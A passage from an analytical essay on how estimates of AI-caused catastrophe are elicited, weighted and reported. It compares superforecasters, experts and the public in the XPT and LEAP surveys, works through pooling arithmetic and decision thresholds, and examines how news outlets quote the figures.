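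The psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes a study in which several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of college students both put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings followed the number of deaths per year. Laypeople could estimate annual deaths fairly well when asked, but their idea of risk also included whether a hazard is new, uncontrollable, or able to kill many people at once.

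AI extinction has all of those features, so a layperson who calls it a "high risk" may be describing the kind of danger more than its probability. A government can legitimately consider that information when deciding what to permit. Slovic thought that experts and the public each had something to contribute, and that officials who dismissed the public as irrational would fail.

### Values inside a probability

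Defenders of public involvement reply that questions of likelihood and acceptability are not entirely separate, because value judgments enter before anyone writes down a number.

The probability of catastrophe depends on how catastrophe is defined. Cremer and Kemp point out that under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI could therefore count as one. Suppose that without a campaign for a ban, AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity and there is a 5% chance of a permanent ban. With the campaign, the chances are 4% and 30%. On Bostrom's definition, the campaign raises the probability of catastrophe from 15% to 34%. If only destruction by AI counts, the campaign lowers it from 10% to 4%.

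Forecasting skill can't settle which definition of catastrophe to use, or what counts as the "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in AI Impacts' question, and experts have no special standing to decide for everyone. An organiser could ask a representative sample of the public which futures should count, and then ask forecasters for the probability of exactly those. The public's answer might also change which causes the question covers, since Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans worry more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worry more about autonomous AI agents.

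Where to place the burden of proof is a second value judgment. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a book chapter on estimating existential hazards, opens with Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than other claims. Someone who agrees will keep their estimate near zero until the evidence is strong. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argues nearly the opposite in *Risk and Rationality* (1991). She holds that when the facts are uncertain, wrongly declaring a dangerous technology safe is generally worse than wrongly declaring a safe one dangerous, because the public bears the harm and seldom gave informed consent to it. Most Americans seem to lean toward her view, since 86% in the Quinnipiac poll supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development.

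Shrader-Frechette's argument also raises the question of which error is worse. Suppose a respondent thinks the right answer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 20%, and must give one number. If understating the risk is as bad as overstating it by the same amount, the best number is 10%. If understating is k times as bad, the best number is k/(k + 1) of the way up the range, which is 15% for k = 3. Raising the answer by a point from there has a one-in-four chance of reducing an understatement and a three-in-four chance of increasing an overstatement, and these effects cancel out because understating is three times as bad. If overstating is three times as bad, the best number is 5%. Three people with identical evidence could therefore report 5%, 10% and 15%.

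This argument has a long history in the philosophy of science. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgments, because how much evidence they need before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey answered in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses at all, since they can report probabilities and let others weigh the consequences. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that settling on a particular probability is itself accepting a hypothesis.

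Jeffrey's answer works for the person with the 0% to 20% range, who can report the average, 10%, and let the government weigh the consequences of error. It works less well when the range itself is a matter of judgment, as it is for AI catastrophe. Nobody has shown that respondents follow Jeffrey's advice, either. Researchers may unknowingly adjust their answers to avoid frightening people or giving false reassurance. Cremer and Kemp object that numbers can make personal intuitions and unrepresentative moral preferences look objective, and an average of experts' credences is open to the same objection.

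The charge that experts' estimates reflect their values supports letting the public help shape the question more than it supports adding the public's estimates. Polling 2,000 more people would add their values and their errors about AI to the pool while leaving the experts' values in it. A better remedy is to settle the definition of catastrophe openly, ask respondents how likely they think it is, and ask separately how much risk they would accept.

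The US National Research Council recommended something similar for environmental and health hazards in *Understanding Risk* (1996). The report described risk assessment as a combination of analysis and deliberation, in which the people affected help to frame the problem from the start. It distinguished getting the science right from getting the right science, because a careful analysis can still answer a question that nobody affected was asking. It gave the public a role in choosing and interpreting the analysis rather than in voting on the numbers.

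Cremer and Kemp's proposals mostly fit this division. They want to separate the study of how likely extinction is from the ethics of which futures are good, and to have assemblies of ordinary citizens approve policies meant to reduce the risk. The weaker part of their case is the claim that wider participation also makes predictions more accurate, which rests on work by Hong and Page and by Landemore.

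The polls would be a poor way to satisfy the democratic argument for including the public, because nearly all of them are American and only about one person in 25 lives in the United States. An assembly drawn from many countries would come closer, and its members would hear evidence before answering. Cremer and Kemp report that citizens' concern and readiness to act often increase when they deliberate. The citizens may have learned something, or the speakers may have been persuasive. Whoever picks the speakers has much the same influence as an organiser who picks the experts. Asking an assembly and an expert panel the same questions about the next two years of AI, and scoring both, would show whether deliberation makes the public's forecasts as accurate as the experts'.

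## How far does the choice of group settle the result?

An organiser with answers from both a citizens' assembly and an expert panel would still have to decide how much weight to give each. The XPT and LEAP each put the same questions to several groups, so their results can be used to measure how much that decision matters.

### One survey, five weightings

In the XPT, 88 superforecasters and 29 AI specialists estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The organisers also asked a sample of the public, whose median was 2%. In LEAP's ninth wave, all three kinds of people answered a question about a major AI-driven harm event by 2050. The table shows the group medians for each question pooled in five ways.

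| Weighting | XPT: extinction from AI by 2100 | LEAP: major harm event by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters only | 0.38% | 70% |
| Experts only | 3% | 62% |
| Both, with every person equal | 1.0% | 63% |
| Both, with each group equal | 1.7% | 66% |
| Public included, with three equal groups | 1.8% | 56% |

The per-person figure for LEAP assumes the group sizes in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which had 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. Averaging individual answers instead of group medians would give higher figures for extinction.

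The extinction estimates of the XPT's two main groups differ by a factor of 7.9. When the pool includes both groups, the weights matter much less, and the three mixed pools range only from 1.0% to 1.8%. An organiser can therefore change the estimate more by leaving out a group than by changing its weight.

The public's effect depends on which poll the organiser uses. The other survey of Americans on extinction from AI by 2100, mentioned earlier, had a median of about 15%. Using that figure instead of 2% raises the pooled estimate for three equally weighted groups from 1.8% to 6.1%, twice the specialists' estimate. The public also has more influence when each person, rather than each group, has equal weight. LEAP's second wave included 1,022 members of the public, about three-quarters of all respondents, and weighting each respondent equally lowers the pooled probability of a major harm event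 to 42%.

Pooling only experts still involves choosing how much weight to give each kind of expert. LEAP's 277 experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. Computer scientists therefore had 23% of the weight among the experts, and think-tank staff had 35%.

### Is the group the largest effect?

The next table compares the choice of group with the other choices that change a published figure. Each row varies one choice and keeps the rest as similar as the surveys allow.

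| What changes | Lower figure | Higher figure | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group (XPT, AI extinction by 2100) | 0.38%, superforecasters | 3%, AI specialists | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Event (XPT superforecasters) | 0.38%, extinction | 2.13%, a tenth of humanity dies | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Mean or median (AI Impacts, 2023) | 5%, median | 16.2%, mean | 3.2 | 11.2 |
| Group (LEAP, a tenth of humanity dies by 2100) | 2.4%, superforecasters | 5%, experts | 2.1 | 2.6 |
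| Wording (AI Impacts, 2023) | 5%, general question | 10%, loss of control | 2 | 5 |
| Survey year (AI Impacts) | 5%, October 2023 | 10%, December 2024 | 2 | 5 |

The largest effect in the table is the difference between the XPT's superforecasters and its AI specialists when measured as a ratio, and the difference between the researchers' mean and median when measured in percentage points. The ratio shows how many times more one group should be willing to pay for safety, and the points show how many expected deaths are at stake. In one experiment on wording, asking members of the public to answer in the form "1 in X" instead of as percentages had a far larger effect than anything in the table. If other groups respond in the same way, the answer format matters more than all these choices together.

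The fourth row comes from a Bloomberg article on LEAP's ninth wave, which Insider.gr relayed in Greek. The row's figures don't assume any particular speed of AI progress. They concern nearly the same event as an XPT question from four years earlier, so the gap between the groups can be compared over time.

| Probability that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by | XPT specialists, 2022 | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Ratio | LEAP experts, 2026 | LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | Ratio |
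|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 3 |
| 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 6.8 | 2% | 0.88% | 2.3 |
| 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 | 5% | 2.4% | 2.1 |

The groups' estimates differ most for the near future, at least as a ratio, so an organiser who publishes only the figures for 2100 will make the groups look closer than they are.

The gap was also much smaller in 2026, for different reasons in the 2030 and 2100 forecasts. Superforecasters' estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, even though 2030 was nearly four years closer. Their estimate for 2100 hardly moved, and the gap shrank because the experts' figure fell from 12% to 5%. That fall probably had more to do with the different kinds of experts on the two panels than with a drop in concern. The XPT drew many of its experts from circles that already worried about such risks, and about 42% of its experts had attended an effective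 altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

### Two camps, and how little weight it takes

The widest gap comes from the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, where the worried camp ended at 20% and the sceptical camp at 0.12%. Let W be the worried camp's share of the weight. The linear pool is:

P = W × 20% + (1 − W) × 0.12%

Solving for W gives the share the worried camp needs for the pool to reach any chosen figure:

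W = (P − 0.12%) / 19.88%

The table also gives the share that the geometric pool would need.

| Pooled estimate | Worried camp's share, linear pool | Worried camp's share, geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 27% |
| 1% | 4.4% | 40% |
| 2% | 9.5% | 53% |
| 5% | 25% | 71% |
| 10% | 50% | 85% |
| 15% | 75% | 93% |

In a linear pool, even a small weight on the worried camp rules out very low answers, but a high answer needs a large weight. Suppose that one of the two camps is right. Somebody who puts the risk at 0.5% must then be 98% sure that it's the sceptics, which is a lot of confidence in a dispute that eight weeks of argument didn't settle. Somebody who says 15% must be 75% sure that it's the worried camp, which is also hard to justify.

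The geometric pool doesn't give such a result. It reaches 1% only when the worried camp has at least a 40% share, so "you can't be that sure they're wrong" supports an estimate of at least 1% only under the linear rule. The linear rule is right if one of the two camps is correct, but less clearly so if both have misjudged the same evidence in opposite directions.

Weighting all 22 participants equally and using the camps' medians gives a pooled estimate of about 10%, but that figure mostly reflects the organisers' decision to recruit equal numbers from each camp. No survey has found any profession evenly split between the two camps. In the XPT, the specialists' figure was 3% and the other group's was 0.38%. The specialists would need 24% of the weight for the pooled estimate to reach 1%, and no weighting could raise it to 10%.

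The gap also depends on the study's strict definition of existential catastrophe, which was either extinction or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. The organisers also asked for the probability that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. The worried camp's median was 32%, and the sceptics, who think extinction nearly impossible, had a median of 1%. A linear pool of these medians is at least 1% whatever the weights, and it reaches 10% when the worried camp has 29% of the weight.

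### When does the choice change a decision?

A pooled estimate matters for a decision only if it can fall on either side of the point where the decision changes. Let p be the probability of catastrophe, f the fraction of that probability a safety measure would remove, and c the cost of the measure as a share of everything the catastrophe would destroy. The measure is worthwhile if f × p is larger than c, which means:

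p > c / f

A measure that removes a tenth of the risk, at a cost equal to 0.1% of what catastrophe would destroy, is worthwhile if the risk is above 1%. It is therefore worthwhile at estimates of 2% and 17%, but not at 0.12%. So the reader of Hanania's article who thought 2% and 17% called for similar policies was right about measures like this one.

The same formula gives the most it would be worth paying, under each estimate, to remove a tenth of the risk. The last column counts only the eight billion people alive today and expresses the cost as an equivalent number of lives.

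| Estimated risk | Highest worthwhile cost | Equivalent in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (sceptical camp) | 0.012% | 1 million |
| 0.38% (XPT superforecasters) | 0.038% | 3 million |
| 2% | 0.2% | 16 million |
| 3% (XPT specialists) | 0.3% | 24 million |
| 17% | 1.7% | 136 million |
| 20% (worried camp) | 2% | 160 million |

Even the sceptics' figure justifies a measure about as costly as a million deaths, if it really removes a tenth of the risk. Independent testing of new models would surely cost far less than that, so nobody needs to settle whose probability is right before requiring it. (The sceptics could still object that testing wouldn't remove a tenth of the risk.)

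Some evidence suggests that people with very different estimates agree about cheap measures. The XPT's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent various existential risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI. The only exception came on a third question, about dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on such risks, where superforecasters gave slightly more to nuclear weapons than to AI after the tournament. In the study of the two camps, one sceptic said the policy response to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should be the same as the response to a 25% chance.

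The choice of group can matter more when a measure would itself do great harm. Suppose a long pause in AI development would halve the risk, but the medical advances it delayed would have saved 240 million people. That is 3% of everyone alive, so the pause is worthwhile only if the risk is above 6%. Estimates of 2% and 17% fall on opposite sides of that threshold, as do those of the XPT's specialists and the worried camp. A government pooling the two camps' estimates would choose the pause only if it gave the worried camp at least 30% of the weight.

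The fraction f matters as much as the probability, but surveys rarely ask about it. If the pause removed only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the threshold would rise from 6% to 30%, and even the worried camp's median would fall below it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction, similarly argues that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular action would change it. The report recommends asking conditional questions, such as how a forecast would change under different investment or diplomatic choices.

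### One number or a spread?

Some specialists in expert judgment would rather not pool estimates at all. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has run many expert elicitations, which are structured interviews in which experts state their uncertainty as probabilities. He discusses when they are sensible in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014). In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, the slides for a talk that draws on that article, he says it is generally better to show the range of experts' judgments than to combine them. If experts rely on very different models of how the world works, the combined figure may not represent anybody's judgment. For instance, a pooled estimate of 10% from the two camps is half the worried camp's median and more than 80 times the sceptics' median.

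Morgan's firmest warning is against feeding a combined judgment into a non-linear model, which he says one should definitely not do. The problem can arise even when a model just multiplies two numbers, as in this example from safety policy. Suppose the worried camp thinks a measure would remove 2% of a 20% risk, a benefit of 0.4 percentage points, while the sceptics think it would remove half of a 0.12% risk, a benefit of 0.06 points. The average of the two benefits is 0.23 points. Averaging the risks (about 10%) and the effects (26%) separately, then multiplying them, gives a benefit of 2.6 points, which is 11 times as much and far above what either camp believes.

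He also doubts that every subject has experts who can forecast it. People may know a great deal about a topic and still have little basis for predicting outcomes, and he thinks this is more likely when the outcomes depend more on how individuals and societies behave. AI catastrophe depends on how companies, governments and possibly AI systems behave, so his warning applies to it at least as strongly as to the climate questions he has studied.

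The case for a single figure is that an official has to decide whether to adopt a measure, even when shown a range. Anyone who rejects the measure with the 1% threshold is acting as if the worried camp deserves less than 4.4% of the weight, and anyone who adopts it is acting as if the camp deserves more. Keith's objection that a share of experts isn't a probability still applies, but it also applies to the unstated weights behind those decisions, and an official who writes the weight down at least lets others dispute it.

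These positions conflict less than they seem to. Morgan objects to a pooled figure that replaces the range, and a decision-maker needs a figure only for a particular decision. Researchers can publish the range along with each group's mean, so that decision-makers can choose their own weights and compute any linear pool. XPT and LEAP summaries mostly give medians, from which readers can only approximate a linear pool, as the tables here do.

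### What a careful report would contain

The organisers should decide whose forecasts to count before they see any answers. Otherwise, someone with the XPT's data could count only experts and publish 3%, or count only proven forecasters and publish 0.38%, and defend either choice afterwards. Morgan advises covering all the major perspectives in the field rather than seeking a representative sample, because an elicitation isn't a poll. For AI catastrophe, that means recruiting committed sceptics as well as safety researchers. Such a panel shows the range of opinion but not how common each view is, so giving its members equal weight in an average makes little sense.

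Other fields have written rules for much of this. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires organisers to define the question well, select suitable experts, decide how to express probabilities, review the evidence with the experts, guard against psychological biases and record the experts' reasoning. Surveys of AI researchers define their questions fairly carefully but can't meet most of the other requirements, because thousands of people answer alone in about 15 minutes.

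Respondents should also be able to say that a question is outside their knowledge. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, reports that its experts missed having this option and had to choose "very low confidence" instead. A machine learning researcher might likewise give a probability that AI systems will develop dangerous goals but decline to guess how governments would react. The paper adds that the combination and type of experts "most certainly" affected the outcome, a caveat that published averages of AI risk seldom include.

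Results should be given as numbers because people can attach very different probabilities to the same word. Morgan describes asking the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board what probabilities they attached to words proposed for cancer guidelines. The lowest probability that members would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude. A committee that called AI catastrophe "unlikely" could include both camps from the study above.

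A careful summary of the XPT might report that the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, 3% among 29 AI specialists and 2% in a sample of the public. It would add that pooling the superforecasters and specialists gives 1.0% if each person counts equally and 1.7% if each group does. It would also give each group's mean beside its median. A journalist could still quote only one number from this short summary, but would have to leave out the others on purpose.

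### Which figure reaches the headline?

The estimates that news outlets choose to quote often differ in the event being predicted as well as the group predicting it. NDTV put Hinton's 10% chance that AI kills everyone beside the MIT panel's 10% chance of a far smaller disaster, and correctly told readers that the MIT estimate was less alarming. But it gave no probability below 10%, so readers wouldn't learn that superforecasters give lower ones.

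IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) covers the same MIT study. The article explains, though its headline does not, that "catastrophe" includes purely financial losses and severe damage to democracy or privacy. It also reports that the experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic. In the study's scenario with pragmatic mitigations, the number was five. The panel and the definition were the same in both cases, so the difference came only from what the experts assumed others would do about the risks.

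LEAP's ninth wave produced several estimates of the chance that a tenth of humanity will die by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's post reported the experts' estimates of 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Bloomberg, in the version on Insider.gr, used the estimates without a scenario, 5% from experts and 2.4% from superforecasters. Bloomberg's choice is better for readers who have no view about the speed of AI progress, and it gave both groups' estimates. Someone could still accurately quote the 10% to alarm an audience or the 2% to reassure one.

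The same problem arises with dates in RAND's report, which was written largely for US officials. The report gives two medians from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are 69 years apart, so an official who saw only one of them could plan very differently from an official who saw only the other.

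Summaries of summaries introduce further errors. *Expert Opinion*, a web page about disagreement over AI risk, gives the XPT's medians for AI extinction by 2100 as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, but those are the medians for extinction from any cause. The mistake is easy to miss because the ratio of six to one is close to the correct 7.9. However, it raises the superforecasters' median from 0.38% to 1%, which is enough to reach the threshold for the measure described earlier.
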